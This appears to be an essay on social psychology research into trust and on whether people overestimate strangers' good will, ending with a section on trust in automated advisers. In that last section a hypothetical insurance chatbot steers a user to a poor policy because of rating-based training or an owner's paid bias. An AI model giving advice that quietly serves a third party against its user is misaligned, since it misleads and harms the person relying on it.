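So far we have assumed that Mina's belief about strangers is accurate. In practice she has to learn what strangers are like by dealing with them, and she learns nothing while she stays with her wholesaler. Experience therefore corrects her if her first estimate is too high, but not if it is too low. Suppose again that 70% of strangers are benign. If Mina thinks the figure is 90%, she leaves, finds that sellers cheat her more often than she expected, and lowers her estimate. If she thinks it is 50%, she stays, and she may believe it for the rest of her life.

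Overestimating good will can help even when the evidence supports a lower estimate. Suppose Mina knows that the new market is equally likely to be good, with 90% benign sellers, or bad, with 40%. She is then warranted in believing there is a 65% chance that the first seller she meets is benign. At those odds, one crate from a stranger brings £4.75 on average, so a buyer who thinks only about the next crate stays with her wholesaler.

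Buying ten crates from ten different sellers would usually show her whether the market is good or bad. Together they would cost her an average of £2.50 compared with staying. If the market was bad, she could return to her wholesaler, provided he would take her back. If it was good, she would make £8.50 on each later crate, £3.50 more than before. Good and bad markets are equally likely, so the trial would gain her an average of £1.75 on each later crate and recover its cost within two. A buyer who wrongly put the chance at 0.70 would leave because she expected to make more on the next crate, and would discover the better market by accident.

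A far-sighted buyer with the accurate belief of 0.65 would also run the trial, because she would include the value of what she might learn. Here the overestimate makes up for short-sightedness, much as Leo's overestimate made up for inertia.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Error management theory, developed by the evolutionary psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss, offers another reason why a bias might help. When one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, natural selection should favour a tendency to make the less harmful one. People accept smoke alarms that go off for burnt toast on the same principle, because a missed fire is far worse. A truster can mistakenly deal with an exploiter or pass over a benign partner. If passing over good partners is the worse mistake, people who lean towards trust will do better.

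Mina has reason to be cautious, at least when buying a single crate. She forgoes £5 if she passes over a benign stranger, but ends up £10 worse off if she leaves her wholesaler for an exploiter. Trying a stranger becomes more attractive if she can keep a good seller and drop a bad one. Over ten crates, a benign stranger would bring her £50 more than her wholesaler, while an exploiter would still cost her only £10 if she spotted the bad fish at once and went back. She would then gain on average if the chance that the stranger is benign is above 10/60, or about 0.17, so she should try one even if four out of five strangers would cheat her.

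According to *The Condition for Generous Trust*, high trusters in Yamagishi's theory choose new partners strictly and leave as soon as a partner betrays them. Computer simulations have represented this behaviour with a rule called "out-for-tat", under which an agent leaves a partner who defects. In these simulations, the rule helped to sustain cooperation.

When missing a good partner is worse than trusting a bad one, it makes sense to take more risks, but not to hold a false belief. Mina could accurately believe that only 30% of strangers are benign and still be right to try one. Error management explains why her estimate might be too high only if people cannot easily adjust how sure they need to be before they act. For example, if people approached only strangers they thought more likely than not to be benign, whatever the stakes, then only a higher opinion of strangers could make them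 bolder.

Yamagishi applied error management to a different decision, whether to cheat. Cheating brings a larger gain in a one-off anonymous exchange, but people who think nobody will find out are sometimes wrong, and their group may then shut them out. Being honest when one could have cheated safely is usually the less harmful mistake. Yamagishi proposed that people therefore follow a "social exchange heuristic": they treat even a one-off exchange as though mutual cooperation were the best result for them, and cooperate if they expect the other person to do so. This would explain why people are kinder to strangers than self-interest requires. But it does not show that people overestimate the kindness of strangers, because a high opinion of strangers may be correct if most people follow the heuristic.

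### What did the experiments test?

Good experimental evidence supports the claim that uncertainty makes people stay with partners they know. *The Emergence of Trust Networks under Uncertainty* (Cheshire and Cook, 2004) describes an experiment by the sociologist Peter Kollock in which participants traded goods. They knew the goods' true value in one condition, but in the other they learned it only after agreeing to a trade, so sellers could misrepresent the goods. In the second condition, participants more often committed to partners who had proved honest, although untested partners might have been more profitable. Cheshire and Cook compare this with the markets for rice, whose quality buyers can judge fairly easily, and rubber, whose quality is harder to judge.

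In the 1995 buyer–seller experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues, uncertainty likewise increased commitment, and groups that faced more uncertainty ended up with more trust between particular partners. Commitment builds trust in a particular seller, and high trusters formed fewer commitments, so Yamagishi and colleagues expected them to trust their particular sellers less, but the experiment did not show this. Perhaps a good opinion of people in general also raises one's opinion of a particular seller, and this makes up for the missing commitment.

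Yamagishi, Watabe and colleagues (1996), in *Trust and commitment under social uncertainty*, again found that uncertainty increased commitment and that low trusters committed more often than high trusters. They also predicted that general trust would matter more when uncertainty was high, but the experiment did not support this. This matters because, in the theory, people need trust only when partners might cheat them. If low trusters are almost as loyal when there is less to fear, some of their loyalty may come from shyness or habit rather than from a low opinion of strangers.

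For *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe (1998) ran one experiment in each country, using the design closest to Mina's decision.

1. A participant has a partner and can stay with that partner or enter a pool of unknown ones.
2. The experimenters set the payoffs so that exchange outside the current relationship brings more on average than staying.
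3. The participant does not know how likely a loss is, or, in another version, how large it would be.

Both kinds of uncertainty made participants more likely to commit, and Cheshire and Cook report that participants gave up sizeable sums to avoid the risk of exploitation. High trusters committed less often than low trusters under uncertainty. Cheshire and Cook add that, in this line of research, low trusters commit soonest, while high trusters take more risks and look for new partners for longer.

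These results fit the theory, but they do not show that overestimation pays. Leaving earned more on average, so a participant who judged the pool accurately and cared only about average winnings would have left. High trusters may have left because they judged the pool correctly, and low trusters may have stayed because they were too pessimistic. Participants may also have differed in how much they minded a loss. The general trust questionnaire cannot show whose expectations were too high. To test whether overestimation pays, an experimenter would have to ask participants what they expected of unknown partners and check whether those who were too optimistic earned more than those who were right.

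In a summary of a 1995–1997 project, Yamagishi, Kollock and colleagues report experiments in which people formed stable commitments when the opportunity cost of staying was low. Some of the experiments compared Japan with the United States. *Commitment-enhancing tools in Centipede games* examines the demand for assurance in a game where two players take turns to cooperate or defect. Some versions let players buy tools that made cooperation more secure. Japanese participants cooperated more than European ones and bought more of the tools. Both groups cooperated more after buying them. When a partner refused to buy, the Japanese participants cooperated less, apparently because they took the refusal as a sign of bad intentions.

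The theory has less support outside the laboratory. Suzuki (2006), in *Social Networks and General Trust*, notes that Yamagishi relied mainly on psychological experiments and that some later social research does not support him. Jagodzinski and colleagues' reanalysis of Japanese national surveys also cast doubt on the idea that committed relations keep general trust low.

### A simulated society

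Experiments last an hour or two, so they cannot show how trust in strangers might develop across a society. In *Trust, cooperation, and market formation in the U.S. and Japan*, Macy and Sato (2002) used a computer simulation to study whether Americans might trust strangers more because they move more between places and social circles.

Their simulated society has 1,000 agents in neighbourhoods of 10 to 100. In each round, an agent meets a random partner from its neighbourhood or from a market open to all, and can refuse to trade, cooperate or cheat. Some agents trust only neighbours they know and avoid newcomers. Others look for signs of character, which are reliable in agents with firm habits but no better than chance in agents who waver. Agents repeat what has worked for them and copy more successful neighbours.

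Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, set out the payoffs. When both agents cooperate, each receives 0.7 minus an opportunity cost. An agent who cheats a cooperator receives 1.0 minus that cost, and the victim receives −0.5. If either refuses to trade, both receive −0.2. The opportunity cost falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the pool of partners grows from one agent to all 1,000. Mutual cooperation is worth 0.7 to each agent in a market that everyone has joined, but only about −0.2 in a neighbourhood of 100. Agents therefore have a strong reason to seek partners in a larger pool if they can avoid cheats.

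At low mobility, agents rarely met strangers and trusted only their neighbours. At moderate mobility, they learned to read signs of character and traded in the market. At very high mobility, trust collapsed because so few agents were trustworthy that reading the signs wasn't worth the effort. Macy and Sato warned that the same could happen in the United States.

Will and Hegselmann rebuilt the model from the published description. They confirmed that moderate mobility raises trust in strangers, but could not reproduce the collapse. In *Reply to Will and Hegselmann*, Macy and Sato (2008) answered that the collapse had appeared only at the upper limit of mobility, and only under some settings. They added that a steady rise in trust fits their explanation of the difference between the two countries better than their own results did. They describe the simulations as "existence proofs" that mobility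 could explain the difference under certain conditions. *Replicating the Macy & Sato Model* is a later pair of programs based on the original code, one of which removes a feature that the original programmers probably did not intend.

The simulation supports the idea that trust in strangers grows where people have reason to leave their circle. But its successful agents trust only strangers who show signs of good character, and cheats in the simulation cannot learn to fake those signs. It therefore shows the value of telling good partners from bad ones, but does not test whether overestimating strangers' good will is useful.

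Mobility may also make strangers more trustworthy, in which case higher trust would not be a bias. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates of how easily others can switch partners*, Sakura Arai, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby recruited participants in the United States and Japan. In both countries, people who thought others could easily form new relationships returned cooperation more and punished defection less. Daniel Nettle, a behavioural scientist, compares this with a market in which customers can easily change sellers. A seller who overcharged or treated people badly would soon lose customers, so buyers can expect decent treatment. Part of what Mina would gain from such a market is assurance rather than good will, since the sellers have an incentive to behave well.

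Cheshire and Cook report that Americans and Japanese cooperated at similar rates in the laboratory when experimenters gave them a new random partner each time. So if Americans can expect more from strangers in daily life, the reason may be their surroundings more than their character.

### When does the bias do harm?

A moderate overestimate helped Leo because 70% of strangers were benign, which was above the break-even point of 67%. Where exploiters are more common, the same kind of error loses money. If only 40% of strangers are benign, leaving brings an average of £1 a crate, and a buyer who believes the figure is 75% leaves and makes £4 a crate less than by staying.

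Trusting buyers may also make exploiters more common. In *Exchange networks, markets and trust*, dishonest traders always earn more than honest ones in the anonymous market, so dishonesty may spread until people retreat to their networks. Honest trade can survive if honest people can identify cheats without too much cost, though some cheats remain. A buyer who thinks too well of strangers to check them weakens the protection that makes trust in the market reasonable.

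The more Mina stands to lose, the more confident she needs to be before she acts, as was true of the financial adviser's clients. Larger losses also increase the effect of a misjudgment. If a bad crate costs her £5, an overestimate of 10 percentage points adds £1.50 to what she expects to make. If it costs her £20, perhaps because it makes her customers ill, the same overestimate adds £3.

The bias is most dangerous when the truster does not notice the harm, because the case for trying strangers depended on leaving the bad ones quickly. The table shows the lowest probability that a stranger is benign at which Mina should try him, if she plans to buy ten crates and returns to her wholesaler once she notices him cheating.

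| Bad crates before she notices | Total loss from an exploiter | Belief needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 | 0.17 |
| 2 | £20 | 0.29 |
| 5 | £50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | £100 | 0.67 |

Researchers disagree about whether trusting people are slow to react to exploitation. Goel, Bell and Pierce list late detection of exploitation and lenient judgment of the trustee among the consequences of over-trust. By contrast, *When Trust Backfires* reports that in repeated games, participants with low initial trust were more likely than those with high trust to keep cooperating after an early defection, and reacted with less distrust and bad feeling. High trusters may therefore leave a cheat sooner once they have seen him cheat, but they may also lose a decent partner who was only being cautious in the first few rounds.

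Reacting quickly does not protect people from harm they never notice. If Mina cannot tell old fish from fresh, she will not leave a seller who cheats her, and dealing with strangers will not correct her opinion of them. She will count each cheat as an honest seller, so her trust may grow with every crate she buys.

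## Do people overestimate strangers' good will, and are trusting people gullible?

Experiments with the trust game suggest that people don't generally overestimate strangers' good will. In this game, one player can hand money to a stranger, who may keep it all. When experimenters compare players' expectations with how strangers behave, they usually find the expectations too low.

### What players expect and what strangers do

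Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning made this comparison in two studies for a 2009 paper, *Do people trust too much or too little?* Participants could keep a small sum ($5 in the first study, €7.50 in the second) or give it to an anonymous partner, in which case the experimenters quadrupled it. The partner could then keep everything or return half, which was double the original sum.

Participants also estimated how many partners would return the money. Separately, they gave the lowest chance of winning at which they would bet the same sum on a lottery that could double it. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer report the results in *Trust versus Rationality*, a 2025 restatement of this research.

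| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Partners expected to return the money (average estimate) | 45% | 59% |
| Partners who returned it | 79% | 90% |
| Chance of winning demanded in the lottery (average) | 62% | 75% |
| Participants whose own answers justified handing over the money | 30% | 30% |
| Participants who handed it over | 64% | 56% |

Participants' estimates of the share of partners who would return money were too low by 34 percentage points in the first study and 31 in the second. Since 79% of partners returned $10, handing over $5 brought back an average of $7.90, which is $2.90 more than a participant had by keeping the $5 out of caution.

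The finding has held up in other groups. In *Trust as a personal resource*, Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues report that about 75% of partners prove trustworthy in such studies and that participants underestimate the figure by 20% to 30%. They have found this in the United States and Europe, among students and other adults, and among children aged eight to ten. They also ran the game in 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank, and every group guessed at least 15% too low.

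The size of the error depends on the partners, though. *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) reports a later experiment at Cornell University in which only 48 of 77 students in the partner's role (62%) chose to return the money. A player who expected 59% of them to return it would have been nearly right.

Returning money is also an imperfect sign of good will. Dunning and colleagues note that partners honour trust less often when the decision to trust is completely private. Some partners may therefore return money because they care how they look, which the Yamagishis would count as assurance. This does not make the participants' estimates more accurate, because they were estimating how many partners would return the money for any reason.

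These results are evidence against the idea that people generally overestimate strangers' good will. They fit better with the milder reading of the Yamagishis' definition, in which trust is a starting point that varies from person to person. If the average player expects 45% of partners to pay and 79% do, someone who expects 75% is both unusually trusting and unusually accurate. High trusters may therefore be less wrong than other people. We can't tell from the averages, because they don't separate the expectations of people with high and low scores on the general trust scale.

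### Why experience does not correct the pessimism

Fetchenhauer and Dunning argue that this happens because people get lopsided feedback, as Mina the restaurant owner did while she stayed with her wholesaler. People usually find out when they have trusted a cheat, but they almost never find out when they have refused to deal with someone honest.

*Why So Cynical?* (2010) tested this. According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, the study had 120 participants, each with €7.50 to keep or risk. They watched 56 short videos of people who had played the partner's role, and decided whether to trust each person. One group got no feedback, another learned what a partner had done only after trusting that partner, and a third learned what every partner had done. Before and after the videos, participants estimated how many of the people were trustworthy.

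All the groups started out too pessimistic about their partners. The group that heard about every partner became less cynical than the other two, which stayed too pessimistic. The original paper describes this improvement as reduced cynicism, but Fetchenhauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the bias disappeared in that group. Paying participants for accurate estimates did not remove the pessimism, so they were not just pretending to be worldly.

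This explanation has a gap, because a player who hears only about the partners she trusted still sees plenty of honest behaviour. Suppose 42 of the 56 people would return the money, but Anna expects only half of them to. She trusts the 28 who look most honest, and 21 of them pay her back. That is 75%, well above what she expected, so it should make her less pessimistic.

It may not, if she credits the result to her skill at judging faces and assumes that the 28 people she rejected would have cheated. She would then conclude that only 21 of the 56 people, or 38%, are honest, and end up more cynical than she began. Had she heard about everyone, she would have learned that 21 of the people she rejected would have paid her too. The experiment did not establish that participants think like Anna, but missing feedback leaves people too cynical only if they guess pessimistically about those they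 rejected, or if they remember betrayals better than repayments. Fetchenhauer and colleagues mention the second possibility.

In *Heuristic Trust* (2025), Krueger, Evans and colleagues use the same asymmetry to defend trusting as a way to learn. People who trust learn something whether or not the partner repays them, so their expectations should become more accurate than those of people who rarely trust. This holds only where the truster can see the betrayal, as in the trust game, where trusters see whether the money comes back.

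Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* reports another suggested explanation, that people underestimate how trustworthy strangers are in order to avoid serious mistakes. This is error management theory again, here used to explain the opposite bias. Because the theory can explain either bias, neither finding supports it much unless somebody separately measures how serious each kind of mistake is.

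### Why people hand over money they don't expect back

The last two rows of the 2009 results show that participants, though too cynical about their partners, handed over the money more often than their beliefs justified. Given what they expected of their partners and the odds they demanded in a lottery, only 30% should have done so, but about twice as many did. (Fetchenhauer and Dunning's 2011 paper gives the share in the 2009 studies as about 70%, which is higher than the 2025 figures but supports the same conclusion.)

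Participants may have given gloomy estimates while privately expecting better. In the 2011 experiment at Cornell, Fetchenhauer and Dunning addressed this by telling each participant the chance that the partner would return the money. They sorted the partners into groups in which either 46% or 80% had chosen to return it. Each participant made two decisions about the same $5: whether to give it to the partner, and whether to bet it on drawing a white ball from an urn with the same odds.

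| Chance of doubling the $5 | Gave it to the partner | Bet it on the urn |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 54.3% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 70.0% | 77.5% |

At odds of 46%, handing over $5 brought back $4.60 on average. Most participants still handed it to a partner, although most refused the same bet on an urn. They knew the odds, so they had not overestimated anyone's good will. The study was small. At the higher odds, 70.0% of 40 participants trusted their partner, compared with 54.3% of 35 at the lower odds. This difference was not statistically significant, but a larger sample might well show that better odds make people trust more. The evidence is firmer that, at the lower odds, participants were more willing to trust a partner than to bet on the urn.

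Dunning and colleagues attribute the contrast to a norm of respect. Keeping the money suggests that the partner is a cheat, and people are reluctant to insult a stranger this way. The researchers report several tests of this explanation.

In one experiment, the partner either chose freely whether to return the money or had to flip a coin. Participants had slightly better odds with the coin, but only 44% handed over their money, compared with 67% when the partner chose. When the coin decided, the partner's character no longer mattered, and participants rated keeping the money as less rude. In another experiment, which Fetchenhauer and Dunning describe in the 2011 paper, more than 60% trusted a partner already assigned to them. When the experimenters said they would assign a partner only to those who handed over their money, roughly 35% did so, since those who kept it would have no partner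 to insult.

In data from a 2014 paper by Dunning, Fetchenhauer and others, the best predictor of trusting was how much more tense and guilty people expected to feel about keeping the money than about handing it over. This explained 13% of the variation in their decisions, compared with 9% for their estimate of the partner's honesty and only 0.3% for their tolerance for risk. Among those who handed over the money, 41% did not want to or had mixed feelings about it, but only 18% had such doubts about whether they should.

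Generosity seems a less likely explanation. In a study that Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite, 57% of participants gave €5 to a partner in the trust game, while 25% bet €5 on a coin flip that could double it. When the coin flip also offered another person the payoffs a partner could receive in the trust game, the share who bet rose only to 28%.

The same reluctance could affect the client of a financial adviser. Dunning and colleagues cite research on advisers who disclose a conflict of interest. The disclosure can make the advice harder, not easier, to turn down, because a client who refuses then appears to accuse the adviser of acting on that conflict. A client may therefore follow an adviser whose good will she doubts.

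### Is there really a norm?

Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser had earlier found the reverse pattern, which they called betrayal aversion. Their participants could keep $10 or gamble it for either $15 or $8. On average, they required at least a 37% chance of getting $15 when a lottery decided the outcome, but 54% when another person did. Someone who cared only about average winnings would have accepted any chance above 2/7, or 29%, in both cases.

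Fetchenhauer and Dunning think the two findings can be reconciled. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked people to name the odds at which they would enter a trust game, so people could stay out without snubbing anyone. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's participants faced a particular partner and had to answer yes or no. They concede that the payoffs also differed. In their game the partner got nothing if the participant kept the money, which may have made keeping it feel selfish. More recently, *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* compared trust games with lotteries in two studies with 841 participants in all. Neither study found betrayal aversion, and participants again risked more on a person than on a lottery.

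Krueger and colleagues object to calling this a norm. They argue that if trusting strangers were a general social norm, cheats could easily exploit everyone who followed it, and third parties would punish people who refused to trust. They cite research in which third parties did not punish such people. They accept the weaker claim that people see those who trust as more moral, and they leave open whether norms make people overtrust once other influences are taken into account.

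The objection is a good one against a rule that people enforce on each other, but it is weaker against the claim that individuals feel awkward about showing distrust. People can feel bound by a rule of politeness even if no bystander would punish them for breaking it. The awkwardness also seems to depend on the setting. In two recent and still unpublished studies by Dunning and colleagues, 63% and 56% of students trusted a partner in the trust game, but only 31% and 36% of the same students cooperated when the experimenters presented the same payoffs as a game in which both players chose at once. Students expected somewhat better behaviour in the trust game, but not by enough to explain the difference. Many did not notice that the two games had anything in common.

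### Are trusting people easier to fool?

Many people assume that trusting people are gullible. In *Trust and Social Intelligence*, Yamagishi describes asking hundreds of Japanese students about two proverbs, one warning that everyone is a thief and the other saying that you will never meet a devil as you walk through the world. By 66% to 34%, the students thought that people who believed the first proverb were smarter. PsyBlog's *Highly Trusting People Better Lie Detectors* (2011) reports that 85% of a group of MBA students expected low trusters to be better at detecting lies.

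Yamagishi and his colleagues found evidence against the view that trusting people are gullible. In two experiments, Kosugi and Yamagishi (1998, *General trust and judgments of trustworthiness*) had participants read stories about a person who was about to act in a trustworthy or untrustworthy way. High trusters reacted more strongly than low trusters to information that cast doubt on the person. Yamagishi, Kikuchi and Kosugi (1999, *Trust, Gullibility, and Social Intelligence*) brought together a series of Japanese experiments with the same result.

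However, a stronger reaction is ambiguous because high trusters start with more trust to lose. In the financial adviser example, 90% of benign advisers and 60% of the others send friendly replies, and the rest send curt ones. Suppose a high truster initially thinks an adviser has an 80% chance of being benign, a low truster thinks the chance is 30%, and both then apply Bayes' rule perfectly.

| | High truster | Low truster |
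|---|---|---|
| Before any reply | 80% | 30% |
| After a curt reply | 50% (down 30 points) | 10% (down 20 points) |
| After a friendly reply | 86% (up 6 points) | 39% (up 9 points) |

The high truster's opinion changes more after bad news and the low truster's changes more after good news, although they read the evidence in exactly the same way. To show that high trusters are more alert, an experiment therefore has to account for their starting opinions. If high trusters ended up with a *lower* opinion of the suspicious person than low trusters did, that would show that they gave the evidence more weight, but they might be giving it too much. In this example, the high truster would have to treat a curt reply as more than nine times as revealing as it is before her opinion fell below the low truster's.

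Hayashi and Yosano challenged the finding in *Trust as an adaptive strategy*. They ran four studies and argue that the social intelligence of high and low trusters is symmetrical, as one would expect if the two groups differ mainly in their initial level of trust. They also concluded from their first survey that the general trust scale Kosugi and Yamagishi had used was a poor index for this kind of research.

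Tests of accuracy avoid the problem because they compare a judgement with the truth. In *Not Pollyannas*, Carter and Weber (2010) showed participants videos of eight simulated job interviews. Four candidates told the truth, and four lied to make themselves more attractive. According to UPI's *More trusting, better at detecting liars* (2010), the candidates were second-year MBA students, and each liar told three significant lies. All the candidates received $20 and hoped for another $20 if a supposed expert in lie detection believed them, so the liars had a reason to be convincing.

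High trusters detected the lies significantly better than low trusters. Four of the eight candidates lied and four told the truth, so a participant who believed everybody or nobody would be right about four of them. Participants therefore could not raise their overall score through general optimism or suspicion, but only by telling the candidates apart.

Eight interviews make a short test, though. A participant who guessed every time would get six or more right about one time in seven, so the scores are some evidence about groups but very little about any individual. The study also covers only one kind of lie, told by one kind of person to an interviewer.

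The reluctance to insult people may also affect lie detection. ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that people consistently register lies in bodily and other nonconscious reactions, but use this information in their conscious judgement only when missing a lie would do more harm than showing distrust. If so, some people who score badly may have noticed the lie and held back from saying so. High trusters might then do better because they are less afraid of making an accusation. This explanation is less plausible for Carter and Weber's result, because their participants were judging strangers on video, who could not take offence.

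### Trust as a by-product of skill

Trusting people might be good judges of others because, according to Yamagishi, both traits come from social intelligence, the ability to read signs of whether other people can be trusted. People with this ability can safely think well of strangers because they will usually spot the untrustworthy ones in time, while people without it are safer distrusting strangers and staying with familiar partners. In *Trust and Social Intelligence*, Yamagishi adds that the two traits develop together. Trusting people deal with more strangers and get more practice at judging them, while distrustful people avoid them and remain poor judges.

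Another possible explanation for the correlation is that trusting people are cleverer in general. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite a study of nearly 10,000 German pupils in which the less cynical ones did better on reasoning, reading, mathematics and computer skills. The link between education and general trust in the Japanese national surveys is consistent with this. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to follow people over time, control for general ability, and see whether skill at judging others develops before trust, after it, or alongside it.

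There is also evidence that very trusting people get cheated. *The Right Amount of Trust* compares people's incomes with how far they think others can be trusted, and finds that income is highest at moderately high trust and lower at both extremes. It suggests that the most trusting people take too many social risks and get cheated more often, while the most suspicious miss profitable opportunities. Either mistake lowers income by about as much as not going to college.

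People who are cheated more often may still be better judges of whom to trust, if they also make more deals. Suppose a trusting trader makes 100 deals a year and a wary one makes 20. If the trusting trader picks a cheat in 10% of her deals and the wary one in 25% of his, she is cheated ten times and he is cheated five times, although her judgement is better. The fall in income among the most trusting is harder to explain this way, and suggests that beyond some point people trust others more than their skill at judging them justifies.

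Longer-term studies are more favourable to trusting people, but their results vary. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite research in the United States and Germany in which trusting people went on to earn more over periods of up to nine years, even after the researchers controlled for education, health and earlier income. They also cite a 2025 study that found no significant effect. These studies test whether income rises with trust overall, so they could miss a drop in income among the most trusting people.

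### Can a good judge of character still be biased?

A person can be too optimistic about strangers in general and still be good at telling which ones are trustworthy. *Judgment Accuracy of Other's Trustworthiness and General Trust*, a Japanese experimental study, concludes that people's default expectation of someone they know nothing about is independent of how they judge a particular person once they have some information.

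Suppose 60 out of 100 sellers are honest, but Nora assumes that 80 are. She has learned to ask each seller an awkward question about the goods, which 5% of honest sellers and 80% of dishonest ones dodge. If a seller answers plainly, Nora puts the chance that he is honest at 95%. If he dodges, she puts it at 20%. She buys only from sellers she thinks are more likely honest than not. She therefore buys from 57 honest sellers and 8 cheats and turns away 32 cheats and 3 honest sellers, so 89 of her 100 choices are right.

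Nora is still biased. The correct figures are 88% for sellers who answer plainly and 9% for those who dodge, so she thinks too well of both groups and, by the standard of evidence-relative overtrust, overtrusts every seller she meets. Her neighbour Paul knows that exactly 60% of sellers are honest but never thinks to ask the question. If he buys from anyone more likely honest than not, he buys from everybody and gets cheated 40 times. He does much worse than Nora, even though his beliefs fit his information perfectly.

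Nora's bias does little harm because her question is so revealing, but her default would matter more with a weaker test. This fits the psychologist Street's theory of lie detection, in which people rely more on general expectations about a setting when the clues about a particular statement are less informative. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so someone who believes a stranger without useful clues may be using a sound general expectation rather than being naive. An anonymous trust game offers no clues about the partner, so a high truster's skill at reading people doesn't help her, and how well she does depends on whether her default is right.

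### Hardin's objection

The political theorist Russell Hardin disagreed that trust is any kind of bias. He argued that you trust someone when you believe it is in their interest to take your interests seriously, usually because they want the relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest. Krueger and colleagues give the example of children, who trust their parents because it is in the parents' interest not to abandon them.

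If trust is a belief of this kind, it can be true or false, and well or badly supported. Someone who has mostly met honest people and expects the next one to be honest has learned from experience. Calling her expectation a bias assumes that she is mistaken before looking at her reasons. The trust-game results strengthen this objection, since the typical player expects too little of others.

Hardin and the Yamagishis disagree partly about words. The Yamagishis would call much of what Hardin calls trust "assurance", because it rests on what the partner stands to gain. A defender of the Yamagishis can point to cases in which the partner stands to gain nothing by being honest. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the players' interests in the one-shot trust game are not encapsulated, apart perhaps from a shared concern for reputation. In their version, the two players' possible payoffs are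 negatively correlated, at −0.42, so what is good for one tends to be bad for the other. Yet most partners still return the money, and players differ in how far they expect this. Encapsulated interest cannot explain those expectations, which a theory of trust between strangers has to explain.

Hardin's supporters could answer that such expectations are optimism about people rather than trust. That preserves his definition but doesn't explain the optimism. Kiyonari and Yamagishi (1999), in *A comparative study of trust and trustworthiness using the game of enthronement*, give a reason to study it. They observe that psychologists and economists had traditionally treated trust simply as a reflection of trustworthiness, whereas in the emancipation theory trust matters in its own right because it leads people to try new partners.

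The best reply therefore accepts half of the objection. An expectation of good will is a belief, as Hardin says, and the evidence may support it. But a bias is a tendency in how someone forms such beliefs, and researchers can detect it only by comparing many of them with the evidence or the facts. Nora's bias is her habit of starting at 80% when the true figure is 60%, not her opinion of any one seller. Where most strangers are honest, though, people with low scores on the general trust scale may be the biased ones.

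## Can people overestimate the good will of an automated adviser?

People can misjudge whose interests an automated adviser serves, and sometimes follow one they have good reason to doubt. It is less clear whether they follow it because they credit it with good will, since advice can influence people in other ways. Some philosophers would say the question makes no sense, because a machine has no good will to overestimate.

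### Can anyone trust a machine?

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. A burglar may rely on a guard's habit of dozing off at night. If the guard stays awake, the burglar will be disappointed but not betrayed. On Baier's account, trust depends on the other person's good will, so failing someone who trusts you can be a betrayal. Karen Jones similarly described trust as optimism about another person's good will and competence. Mark Ryan and others have applied these accounts to AI and concluded that people can rely on it but cannot trust it.

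In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument that genuine trust requires a partner who can act out of good will or respond to commitments, and that AI lacks the mental states for either. *Who to Trust, How and Why* offers a compromise, the "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology for its functions and trust the company that supplies it.

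Others want to keep using the word "trust" for machines. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty with this. If trust is only a belief that a system works, a trustworthy system is hardly different from a reliable one, but if trust requires good will, "trustworthy AI" is a category error. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) compares theories of trust by whether they separate trust from reliance, explain enough, fit the feelings that go with trust, and make sense of distrust.

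Everett and colleagues point out that people may treat machines as partners even if the philosophers are right. People apply social rules to computers and attribute personalities to them. In a preprint that their review cites, participants said that "I trust the AI" sounded natural but "I trust the moon" did not. The security expert Bruce Schneier considers this confusion dangerous. In *AI and Trust*, he predicts that people will think of AI systems as friends when they are services, and that the corporations controlling them will take advantage.

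This dispute need not undermine the Yamagishis' account, because they locate the bias in the truster, and a user can expect good will from a machine whether or not the machine is capable of it. But if the machine has no good will, any such expectation is an overestimate, however well the machine serves her, so identifying the overestimate does not help her decide whether to take its advice. It is more useful to ask whether she overestimates how well the advice will serve her when her interests conflict with somebody else's, which can be answered even if the machine has no motives.

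### Three things a user may misjudge

Suppose Clara asks a chatbot on a price-comparison website which home insurance to buy, and it recommends a poor policy. She may have misjudged its competence, the aims its training gave it, or the aims of the people who built it or pay for it.

| What Clara misjudged | Why the advice was poor |
|---|---|
| The system's competence | The chatbot confused the flood cover in two policies. |
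| The aims its training gave it | The developers trained it on customers' ratings, and customers gave high ratings to cheap policies, even those with gaps in the cover. |
| The aims of the people behind it | An insurer pays the website for each sale, so the owners set the chatbot to favour that insurer. |

"Aims" is shorthand here for the effect of training, since a system can tend to make certain recommendations without wanting anything. Only the website's owners can literally have good or ill will towards Clara. But like a lack of good will, this tendency may result in advice that fails her even when the system has the information to do better.

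*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* describes three bases of trust in Lee and See's model of trust in automation: performance (how competent the machine is), process (how it works) and purpose. Purpose covers the designer's intent and whether the designer is well disposed towards the user. *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* raises a similar concern that intelligent machines may have hidden motivations, and asks who programmed them.

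*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* comes close to applying the Yamagishis' idea to machines. It suggests that people might overtrust a machine's benevolence or purpose, for example because marketing makes it seem better intentioned than it is, and it gives Apple's slogan about iPhone privacy as an example. Such overtrust requires users to see the machine as an extension of its designer, so that their opinion of the designer carries over to the machine. The paper presents this as a possibility, does not test it, and does not use the 1994 definition. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) cites Yamagishi's later work on gullibility, but citing that work is not the same as applying the definition. Extending the Yamagishis' account to automated advisers is therefore an inference from what they wrote about people.

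Some evidence suggests that a person's default expectation of strangers carries over to machines. Everett and colleagues report that people's tendency to trust other people correlates with their tendency to trust automation at about 0.45 in England, and less strongly in Germany and Singapore. In England, each tendency therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. People who trust others more may start with a better opinion of an automated adviser, but we cannot tell from the correlation whether they expect it to be competent or to be on their side.

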